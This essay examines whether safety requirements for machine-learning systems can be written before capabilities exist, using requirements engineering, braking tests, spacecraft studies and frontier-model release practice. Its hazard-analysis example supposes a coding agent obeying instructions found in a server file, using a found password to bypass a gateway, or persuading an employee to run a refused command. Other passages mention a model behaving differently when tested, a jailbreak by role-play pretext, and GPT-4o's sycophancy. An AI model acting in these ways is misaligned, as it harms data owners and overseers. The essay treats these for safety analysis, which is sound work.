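# Can safety requirements for machine-learning systems be written before their capabilities exist?

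## What a safety requirement says and what it assumes

A safety requirement states what must be true for a system to be acceptably safe. Aircraft and car engineers normally write safety requirements before they design anything, then build to them and check the product against them. Developers of machine-learning models, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, mostly train a model first, test it to find out what it can do, and then decide what protection it needs. Software engineers, AI companies and regulators disagree about whether the requirements could be written first for these models too. The disagreement is easier to follow with some vocabulary from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for and what the world must be like for it to work.

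### A car that must brake for people

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car that has to brake by itself for pedestrians, simplified to two components. The detector, a machine-learning model, takes in camera images and reports pedestrians, each with a confidence level. The controller, ordinary hand-written logic, applies the brakes when the detector reports someone within a set distance.

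The harm is the car hitting a person. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. Here, the hazard is the car approaching a crossing at speed without responding to what is in front of it. This leads to injury if someone steps out, but not if the crossing is empty. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit pedestrians.

That sentence mentions no camera or software, which fits the software engineer Michael Jackson's view of requirements. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) placed requirements entirely in the environment, the part of the world where people will notice the machine's effects. The machine interacts with that environment at only a few points. In the braking car, it only receives light through a lens and sends a command to the brakes. A specification states what the machine must do for the requirement to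 be met, and Jackson restricted it to those points of contact so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about roads or people.

A brake command keeps a pedestrian unharmed only if certain domain assumptions hold. These are the beliefs about the world outside the machine on which the specification relies. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while domain assumptions claim to be facts. Van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines* that this difference matters in practice, because engineers can negotiate or weaken a wish but not a description of how the world is.

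Jackson and Pamela Zave joined the three kinds of statement in a 1997 paper called "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave later summed up its message: where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing". Bennaceur and colleagues write the relation like this:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The comma means "together with" and ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation where D and S are both true. Jackson wrote E for D and ⊢ for ⊨, but also required that R follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. If the argument needs another fact about roads, that fact has to go into D, where somebody can check it.

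For the braking car, a simplified version might run:

- R: if a person is in the car's path, the car stops before reaching them.
- S: if a human outline appears in the camera image within braking distance, the machine commands full braking.
- D1: a person in the car's path produces a human outline in the camera image, in time.
- D2: when the machine commands full braking, the car stops within the braking distance.

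When a person steps out, an outline appears (D1), the machine commands braking (S), and the car stops (D2). R no longer follows if any one of these three steps is removed.

### Meeting the specification and hitting someone anyway

The relation also shows where to look when a machine meets its specification but disaster still follows. The textbook case is an airliner that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, the brakes did not work for nine seconds after touchdown, and the plane ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. The inquiry found that the braking software had worked as specified. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the cause may have been an unstated domain assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. But on a wet runway, a plane can slide on a film of water without its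 wheels turning.

In the braking car, D2 fails in much the same way on ice. Regulators deal with this by writing the assumptions down. The US standard *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) aims to reduce deaths and injuries from crashes in which drivers brake too little or not at all. It requires the car to brake for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h, and to avoid touching a mannequin in a series of test runs. The runs take place on a dry, smooth, almost level road, with no rain or fog and nothing obstructing the sensors. A child-sized mannequin appears in only one type of run, in daylight, coming out from behind two parked vehicles. A car could pass every run and still hit a child on a wet night. The tests need fixed conditions because their results would otherwise differ from track to track, but those conditions cover far fewer situations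 than the standard's purpose does.

D1 looks safer than D2, because it seems obvious that a person looks like a person. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for crash prevention, had long tested night-time braking with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests with different clothing, in which researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The figures below show the average share of its speed that each car lost before impact, where 100% means it stopped in time. They are for dipped headlights and a crosswalk lit to 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends.

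| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strips help human drivers, who recognise the pattern of moving limbs. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing them, under any lighting. The Honda had earlier earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test. That rating relied on an unstated assumption, as a specification can, that people on the road at night look like the test dummy.

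Those figures come from *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), which counted collisions in 59% of 167 trials. Kidd and Spivey could not establish why the strips made two of the systems fail. They guess that the detectors registered a set of segments instead of the whole human form they require, which would make D1 false in the sense above. They also suspect that standard mannequins encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly. The study tested only three cars, and the strips were on black clothes, whereas road workers wear them on fluorescent ones. In 2025 the motoring organisation AAA tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the system. So the problem can persist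 with proper workwear, though not in every car.

Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three ways to repair a failure like this. Engineers can change the machine, for instance by training the detector on more pictures of reflective clothing. They can rewrite the requirement. Or they can revise the domain assumptions to make explicit the conditions under which the argument holds. In a driving simulator, the group found failures with child pedestrians, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They attributed the failures in extreme fog to poor assumptions about where the car would operate. Revising those assumptions to exclude such fog makes the entailment valid again, but it protects people only if the car is then kept out of the fog.

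### Programmed and trained systems

Specification S above uses the phrase "a human outline", but nobody ever wrote down what that means for a trained detector. A programmer who builds the braking controller writes its rule directly, and a colleague can compare the code with the specification. A developer who trains a detector supplies example pictures and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the error is small. Those numbers encode the rule for recognising a person, which may differ from the one the developer had in mind where there were few examples. When the Mazda fails to slow for reflective strips, it is therefore hard to tell whether the detector violated its specification or an assumption about the world was false.

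Still, the detector has one job, chosen by its makers, whereas a general-purpose model is trained on broad data and used for many tasks not fixed in advance. The usual example is a large language model, which is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. That collection includes chemistry lectures, computer code and sales letters, and any skill that helps predict some of it tends to lower the model's error. A capability is something a trained model can do, whether or not anyone intended it. Training produces an error figure but no list of capabilities, so developers have to test the model to find out what it can do. Users continue to discover capabilities after release, because a new way of asking, or a new tool connected to the model, can bring out an ability that earlier tests missed.

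Jackson's framework can accommodate this. He noted that the line between machine and environment depends on what is given and what remains to be built. People who write the core of an operating system treat the rest of the computer as given. Similarly, an engineer building protections around a finished model must treat the model as given. Its capabilities then belong in D, among the facts to discover, even though the engineer's own company made the model. A carmaker has to guess about weather and clothing, but the developer of a general-purpose model also has to guess about the product itself.

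### Five parts of a requirement for an AI model

In an invented example, a company sells a general-purpose model that can speak. For such a model, "it must not cause serious harm" is a requirement in Jackson's sense, but it gives a developer little to act on. A usable requirement needs more parts. The five below are a working division for comparing proposals, not an established standard.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
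|---|---|---|
| Harm | What must not happen | Thieves empty bank accounts by impersonating the owners on the telephone |
| Capability | What a model would have to be able to do to make that much likelier | Hold a live conversation in a copied voice well enough to pass a bank's identity check |
| Test | How the developer would find out | Fifty staged calls to bank clerks who have agreed to take part; five successes are enough for concern |
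| Safeguard | What lowers the risk | The service blocks any copied voice without recorded consent from its owner |
| Consequence | What follows if the safeguard is missing | The company does not sell the voice feature until the block works |

The staged calls are an evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Five successes in fifty is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as filtering the model's output or protecting its files against theft.

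Every row depends on its own domain assumptions. The test result is informative only if the clerks who volunteered are about as watchful as clerks on an ordinary afternoon and the testers try as hard as thieves would. The block works only if nobody steals the model and runs it without the block. Any of these assumptions can fail, as one did in the case of the black shirt and blue trousers.

If the company had had to fill in the table before any model could speak, it could easily have written the first row, because impersonation fraud is older than computers. It is less clear that anyone would have thought of the second row, or chosen a test for the third that still measured the right thing years later. The question is which of the five parts a developer or regulator can write before the capability exists. A part counts as written only if its wording is definite enough that the developer and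 an outsider would agree on whether the developer had complied. A capability exists, in the sense used here, once tests have shown it in at least one model.

Regulators can write a safety requirement before the technology can meet it, as US regulators did with the braking standard. They published it in May 2024 for cars built from September 2029, and on November 24, 2026 they proposed a delay to 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an announcement by the road safety agency NHTSA, quotes the agency's administrator as saying that the technology had progressed less than expected, and preliminary tests of 2025 car models found problems at high speed and in low light. The regulators wanted this capability and could describe it, but they misjudged when it would arrive. By contrast, requirements for a general-purpose model have to cover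 abilities that the developer may not want, may not have imagined, and may get from the next training run.

There are four competing views on how to set safety requirements for machine-learning systems. Supporters of specification-first practice think engineers should settle the requirements before they design and build a learned system, as they should for any other system. Supporters of build-then-evaluate practice would train the model first, test it, and add safeguards based on the results. Others favour if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place, even if that requires a delay. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies on severe risks that developers publish for their most capable models, use this approach. A fourth group would have regulators require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system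 is acceptably safe for a stated use, but let the developer decide what goes into it.

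## The case for writing requirements first

Supporters of writing requirements first point out that people can name a harm, such as impersonation fraud, without knowing how the machine that might cause it will work. Engineers can work backwards from such a harm to the conditions that would cause it, and from those conditions to rules that any design must obey. These rules can then shape the design. An engineer who knows from the start that one faulty sensor must never stop an engine will fit a second sensor, which is harder to do once the engine is built.

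### Tracing a test back to a hazard

The aviation and car industries apply this reasoning through record-keeping. Under DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities use to judge aircraft software, engineers rate how severe each possible failure would be, from no effect to catastrophic, and the rating sets one of five levels of rigour for the software. They write high-level requirements, break them down into low-level ones detailed enough to program from, and only then write the code. At each stage they record which higher-level item justifies each new one. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Improving Software Reliability in Satellite and Spacecraft Applications* shows a common form of this record, a table matching high-level requirements to source files.

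Thrust reversers are a simple example. They redirect a jet engine's thrust forwards to slow the plane after landing, and the hazard is that one opens in flight. One requirement is that the software rejects the command to open unless the plane is on the ground. Low-level requirements define which sensor signals count as "on the ground", and a definition of this kind may have caused the Warsaw accident. A tester then simulates the command at 10,000 metres and checks that the software rejects it. The record links the hazard to the requirements and the test, so a reader can trace the connection in either direction.

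The record also reveals code that nobody asked for. If the tests written from the requirements never run some of the code, the team has to explain why. Either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose and should be removed. A developer who applied this rule literally to a general-purpose model would have trouble releasing it, because most of its abilities were not specified in any requirement.

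ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for electronics in cars, also begins with hazards. For the braking car, one hazard is braking hard on a motorway with nobody ahead. Engineers rate how badly each hazard could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises, and how well the driver could keep control. These ratings determine how strict the development process has to be. Each hazard that matters gets a safety goal, and the detailed requirements follow from that goal. Engineers disagree about how well the standard fits a trained component such as the pedestrian detector.

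### A hazard analysis for a coding agent

Tracing is only as good as the list of hazards it relies on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a method for drawing up that list. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the method for practitioners, who can begin it while a system is still only a concept.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which a person or computer sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Many older methods focus instead on which components might break. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft coming in to land. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that the spacecraft has touched down. The computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air and the spacecraft crashes, although no component has failed.

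The method has four steps, shown in a diagram in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020). In the invented example below, a company asks an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs commands by itself, to move a customer database from a rented server to a new one. The rented server goes back on Friday.

The company wants to avoid losing its customers' records for good and having strangers read them. Two hazards could lead to these losses.

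- H1: the company does not have a complete copy of the records that somebody has checked.
- H2: customer records are on a machine that the company does not control.

Negating each hazard gives a safety constraint. The company must always have a complete, checked copy of its records, and no records may be on a machine outside its control. A database administrator could have written both constraints decades before coding agents existed.

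In the control structure, the engineer gives the agent its task and can stop it. The agent sends commands to a gateway, a program that passes permitted commands on to the servers. The servers' output goes back to the agent, and the engineer sees only the agent's summary. Drawing this diagram already reveals a weakness, since the engineer has to supervise the agent using only what the agent reports.

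**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command in turn and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "delete the old copy", they come out like this:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves the old copy in place and the server goes back with it (H2) | Delete the old copy before the server goes back |
| Given when unsafe | The agent deletes the old copy while the new one is incomplete (H1) | Do not delete while any record is missing from the new copy |
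| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old copy before anyone has checked the new one (H1) | Delete only after the check |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent breaks off with half the records still on the old server (H2) | Continue until no records remain on the old server |

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might delete the old copy too soon because the copying program reported "finished" after skipping a locked table. As with the lander, the controller would be acting on false information. The agent might also read the words "remove old data" in a file on the server and mistake them for an instruction from the engineer, or it might find an administrator's password and reach the server without going through the gateway. These causes lead to requirements for other parts of the system. The copying program must report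 how many records it copied, the gateway must refuse the deletion until that number matches the number in the old copy, and nobody may leave passwords in files that the agent can read.

Most of these requirements limit what the agent is allowed to do, so the company can write them without first measuring the agent's capabilities. This is a large part of the appeal of writing requirements first. The password is different, because how much effort to spend on that route depends on how likely the agent is to find and use it.

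### Errors on two spacecraft

Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied the causes of dangerous software errors in a 1993 paper, which Colyer (2017) summarises in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz selected, from the errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software, those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo). Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely.

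In about half of the cases (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. These faults arose mainly because people had not recognised or understood the requirements. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause, a requirement was missing altogether. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design stage, so safety-related errors tended to begin earlier. One of Lutz's six recommendations was to identify hazards early in the analysis of requirements.

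Later work on aerospace failures supports the same conclusion. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (Colyer, 2017), a summary of a paper by Leveson, reports that in nearly all software-related aerospace accidents the software behaved as designed, but the design was unsafe for the system as a whole. NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact software failures in aerospace and attributed 40% of the errors to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations.

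These studies are good evidence that requirements matter, but weaker evidence that writing them first is enough. The Voyager and Galileo teams worked from written requirements, yet testers found the gaps only when they ran the assembled software. The figures also do not compare projects that specified requirements early with similar projects that did not.

### Whether late fixes cost more

Writing requirements first may also save money. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in the 1970s and 1980s that errors become far more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a project. In his data from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, the cost rose about a hundredfold before delivery. NASA's software engineering handbook still includes a version of this claim, that fixing a problem after delivery costs 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it during testing. If Boehm was right,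 time spent on requirements saves many times what it costs.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the citations for the belief that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix late. Nearly all led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but only one used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Even so, when the group asked professional software engineers about eleven supposed laws of their field, the engineers agreed most strongly with this one.

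The group then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged when each defect entered the product, when they removed it and how long the removal took. The table shows the removal times for defects that arose in the requirements.

| Stage at which developers removed the defect | Median time | Time within which they fixed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 min | 42 min |
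| Design inspection | 9 min | 38 min |
| Code inspection | 13 min | 45 min |
| Unit test | 10 min | 40 min |
| Integration test | 33 min | 95 min |
| System test | 24 min | 126 min |

Times rise somewhat in the last two stages, though by far less than a hundredfold, and they vary so much from defect to defect that the differences are not statistically significant.

Menzies and colleagues do not claim that the effect never occurs. The projects had a median length of two months and a median team of six people. All of them used the same development process, which was designed to catch errors early and came from the institute that employed two of the researchers. The researchers had no data from after delivery, so they could not test the claim in NASA's handbook, and they had no evidence either way about software for safety-critical systems. They mention the basic design of an aircraft carrier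 as a possible exception, because an early mistake there may be too expensive to undo, whereas the software for its radar displays can change as the work goes on.

AI developers can meet some safety requirements fairly cheaply after a model is finished, for example by filtering its output. Other requirements can only be met by a new training run, which is more expensive. The cost argument for writing requirements first is therefore strongest for those that affect training itself, such as what to leave out of the data. For the rest, the argument has to rely on safety, because developers may discover a missing requirement through an accident.

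### Hazard analysis and guarantees for AI

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf brought hazard analysis to language models while working at OpenAI. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues applied it to Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. They drew up a set of possible harms and looked for hazards that could lead to them, judging each by its likelihood and severity. But they first evaluated what Codex could do, because the hazards of machine-learning models are often poorly understood.

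Codex could handle problems involving two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It worked best on tasks that fit in a single function or module, and it failed on programs that run several processes at once. An analyst can use findings like these to judge which hazards are realistic, but they go out of date. The agent in the database example works across several servers, which Codex could not have planned. An analyst relying on the 2022 results would have thought that agent's hazards unlikely. Khlaaf and colleagues took a method from specification-first engineering but applied it to a finished model, after testing what it could do.

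A more ambitious proposal would replace much of that judgement with mathematics. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

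This is close to the relation D, S ⊨ R. The world model corresponds to the domain assumptions D, the AI system to S, and the "safety specification" to R. The specification is a requirement in Jackson's sense because it concerns effects in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and to be conservative where it cannot be exact.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other motorists may start to drive more aggressively around such cars. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave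 differently. As a precedent, they point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

However, harm can't be measured in a standard unit, the way an engineer can state the load on a bridge in tonnes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. How serious this problem is depends on the system. For the database move, a team could plausibly model a few servers and a fixed set of commands. For a chatbot that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict what those people do with the advice.

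### When proof becomes cheap

Until recently, the labour of proving anything about real software was itself an obstacle, which language models are now removing. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that the models suit this task unusually well because a small, trustworthy program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the biggest demonstration so far, in which the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries (ready-made code that other programs use) in a project with the verification firm Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that the proofs apply to the compiled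 code, the version that a machine runs.

Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs. The proved property is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The guarantee covers 239 starting points in the code and holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

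The specifications took very little work to write. According to OpenNET, the team converted the existing tests into formal specifications automatically. This worked because almost no one wants a library to crash, so nearly the same specification applies to all of them. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard, which people had written decades earlier. In both cases, someone had already decided what the code should do.

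When proofs are easy to produce, the specification therefore becomes the scarce part, wherever one does not already exist. The domain assumptions also matter more. The proofs do not cover a file larger than the assumed size, or a processor that behaves differently from the modelled one. They apply to ordinary code, not to the model that wrote the proofs. In the database example, the company could have a proof for every line of its software and still lose its records, because the software would correctly carry out the agent's mistaken deletion.

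### Hazards that nobody thought of

A list of hazards can include only those its writers imagine. Leveson acknowledged this limit in a 1991 list of assumptions that often prove false, which Lutz cited. One of those assumptions was that engineers can anticipate and correctly specify how software should behave in all circumstances.

STPA reduces the dependence on inspiration by making the analyst check each command for four ways it could be unsafe. Someone brainstorming about an agent with database access would quickly think of a wrongful deletion, but might well overlook the danger of failing to delete something. Wording a constraint in terms of effects also helps. "No records may be on a machine outside the company's control" forbids every way of leaking them, including ways nobody has invented yet, although the gateway can block only the routes its programmers knew about.

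Another remedy is to bring in people to find fault. In a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for arguing that an autonomous system with machine-learning components is safe. Reviewers write down "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, such as an unaddressed hazard or a gap in the testing. They can also build a counter-case to try to refute a claim outright. The group held two workshops at which outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. More critics will find more gaps, but they too can raise only the doubts that occur to them.

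Engineers can also write requirements for how a system handles unexpected situations, which Lutz recommended as part of "defensive design". For instance, the coding agent might have to ask the engineer before running any command that is not on an approved list. In the car industry, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including in situations the designers did not foresee. An approved list is practical for an agent with one job, but a company selling a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will use it for, and a model that refused every unlisted task would lose most of its value.

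STPA has the most difficulty when a new ability changes the control structure. Suppose the agent becomes persuasive enough to talk another employee into running a command that the gateway has refused. The analyst's diagram shows no line from the agent to that employee, so nobody has checked the four ways the agent's messages to the employee could be unsafe.

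## The case for building first and testing afterwards

If the company tested its coding agent on invented records, the gap in the analyst's diagram might show up within a day. The agent would message the other employee, someone would notice, and the analyst could add the missing line. Supporters of building first and testing afterwards see this as the normal way to find requirements for a learned system, because they think people are far better at recognising problems when they occur than at listing them in advance. Software engineers had a similar argument about hand-written programs decades before language models.

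### Doubts within software engineering

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer gave two reasons for disputing the advice to finish a specification before starting to build. The available technology may be unable to do what the specification demands, so the specification has to change. A choice made while building may also suggest a feature worth adding. For example, a programmer who builds a text editor's search command from an existing routine may find that the routine also handles wildcards, symbols that stand for any letter, and decide to offer them to users.

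Their main example was a machine that sorts packages. The machine reads which bin each package should go to, and the package then slides down a branching chute with a switch at every fork. The obvious specification requires every package to reach its bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and a switch cannot safely move while a package is inside it. If one package catches up with another that is bound for a different bin, the switch has no time to reset and the one behind goes the wrong way. The specification therefore has to allow some mistakes. It also needs clauses that would make no sense if delivery were perfect, such as a rule that one misrouted package must not send others astray.

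A careful analyst might have predicted the bunching from a drawing of the chutes. The example supports the claim that specifying and designing inform each other, but it does not prove that engineers must build the whole machine before they can specify it.

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, argued that nobody has ever derived a software system step by step from its requirements. Customers rarely know exactly what they want. Programmers learn many facts that affect the design only when they write the code, and some of those facts force them to backtrack. Companies also reuse software from other projects because it is good enough and saves effort. This last reason applies to almost every product that runs on a general-purpose model, since the model comes with many abilities that the product does not need.

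Even so, Parnas and Clements wanted teams to write requirements documents. They advised teams to "fake" the ideal process by producing the documents it would have produced and correcting them whenever something changed. Where a fact was missing, they said, the writers should mark the gap and design the software expecting the answer to change. They cited a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Testers were still using the document to choose their tests years after it was written.

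Barry Boehm, whose cost figures had encouraged early specification, proposed a more flexible approach, the spiral model, in 1988. A project team repeats a cycle in which it sets objectives, compares ways of meeting them, and identifies the uncertainty most likely to make the project fail. It then works to reduce that uncertainty, often by building a prototype, and plans the next cycle. The amount of early specification depends on the risk. A team replacing a payroll system with settled rules could specify nearly everything first, whereas a team unsure whether pilots can read a new display would build a rough version and show it to pilots.

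### Requirements discovered in flight

Lutz's study of Voyager and Galileo had supported early hazard analysis. A decade later, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), Lutz and Ines Carmen Mikulski measured how much people still learn about requirements after a system exists. They examined 326 anomaly reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers and the 189 most critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. Staff file these reports whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect. In 65 of the test reports (20%) and 25 of the flight reports (13%), someone had discovered a new requirement or found that they had misunderstood an old one.

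| What people discovered, and the response | Reports from testing | Reports from flight |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement; engineers changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement; operators changed their procedures | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstanding; staff corrected the documents | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstanding; nobody changed anything | 22 | 4 |

The misunderstandings could be dangerous too. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski later objected to the phrase "requirements elicitation" because it suggests that a good process can find every requirement early.

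The best evidence for building first is a set of eleven software requirements that engineers added while spacecraft were in flight. *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) reports that seven dealt with rare events and four made up for hardware problems. In one case, debris temporarily prevented a spacecraft from determining its position. In another, a damaged solar panel could not unfold as planned. The earlier requirements had rarely been wrong, but they had not covered these situations. Lutz and Mikulski found it difficult to see how better requirements work during development could readily have prevented the additions.

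They nevertheless recommended more hazard analysis before launch, because rare events caused most of the new requirements and the consequences were serious enough to justify the effort. The serious flight anomalies led to new requirements instead of corrections to old ones, which they took as a good sign for testing. Staff filed an anomaly report when behaviour departed from what they expected, so the reports depended on earlier requirements. A team with no stated expectations would have had more trouble telling an anomaly from normal operation.

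### Targets that depend on the data

Machine learning gives developers a further reason to wait, because they cannot tell how well a model will perform until they have trained it. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed only four data scientists about this, two from research and two from industry, for about an hour each.

One data scientist, who worked on systems for cars, described a conflict with European privacy law. A company must tell people what it will use their data for, so it has to know what data a model needs before developing it. The data scientist might expect to need about 20 of 100 items of personal information, without knowing which 20. The company has to ask for all 100, and its lawyers then object that it is collecting 80 it does not use.

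Vogelsang and Borg concluded that a specification can state the expected performance on training data, which developers can check as soon as training ends, but that performance in real use can only be "desired". They also cite a survey in which engineers named requirements work as the hardest part of building machine-learning systems, because nobody can estimate the achievable accuracy beforehand. In a much broader review, *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024) mapped 126 papers and found that specifying requirements was among the most common challenges. They attribute this to training from examples, which replaces the usual process of writing code from stated requirements.

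But the interviewee with the privacy problem also said that a successful project needs clear requirements, above all a clear measure of success. Another described what can go wrong without one. If 10% of a database's records contain errors, a model that never reports an error is 90% accurate, so a customer who had asked for 90% accuracy would have to accept a useless model. To avoid this, the customer has to know roughly how common errors are, which does not require a trained model. These interviews therefore support leaving the target figure open until after training, but they give no reason to leave open what the figure will measure.

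### From training run to release

The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have made building first into a routine. In the invented case of the company with a speaking model, it might go like this:

1. The company trains the model on a large collection of speech and text. Nobody asked for voice copying, but the finished model can copy a voice from a short recording.
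2. Testers run evaluations, including the fifty staged calls to bank clerks.
3. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, looks for harmful uses that the standard tests miss. One member gets the model to imitate a real customer by saying that they are rehearsing a play.
4. Engineers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse such requests and build the block on copied voices, and the red team attacks again.
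5. The company releases the model in stages, first to its own staff, then to a few hundred customers, then to everyone.
6. Staff and automatic filters monitor its use for signs of fraud.
7. A fraudster finds a way round the block. The company repairs it and adds the trick to the tests for its next model.

The safeguards in this loop respond to abilities the model actually has. An analyst working before the training run might have spent months on dangers that never appeared and missed the play rehearsal. Khlaaf and colleagues also evaluated Codex before judging which hazards were realistic.

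In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its release tests had not specifically measured flattery, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Engineers could have written "the model must not flatter users into bad decisions" years earlier, but OpenAI did not decide to add a flattery test that could stop a launch until a bad release exposed the problem.

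The routine differs from Boehm's spiral in when most of the money is committed. Boehm wanted teams to deal with the greatest uncertainty before that point. A frontier developer pays for the training run first and learns most about the model's dangers afterwards, when it has a strong commercial reason to release the model. Tests on smaller models and unfinished versions can reduce the problem, to the extent that the final model resembles them.

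### Revising the rules along with the product

The same reasoning can apply to the rules themselves. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies should publish rough safety policies early and improve them through use, as they do with their products. Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and disclosed being married to the president of Anthropic and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

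The argument starts from a comparison with nuclear power, where US regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core and release radioactivity. The possible harms from AI are more varied and less well understood. To manage the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer would want to know which steps the model could make easier, for what sort of person, and by how much. The concern is future systems, so there are no past incidents to count and no proven safety programmes to copy. Karnofsky thinks that mature methods could take decades to develop.

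Some people would therefore delay AI until the methods are ready, while others would delay regulation. Karnofsky finds both unattractive over such a long period and expects early, imperfect practice to produce the data that better methods need. In this view, critics who demand rigour now are comparing rough policies with rigorous ones that do not yet exist, when the likely alternative is to do very little. They should instead ask how often a company revises its policy, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

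Karnofsky acknowledged that the record was thin by that standard. In December 2024, companies had published few revisions, and many had no policy at all. Governments would find the approach even harder, because every change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky suggested that governments could require general features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies.

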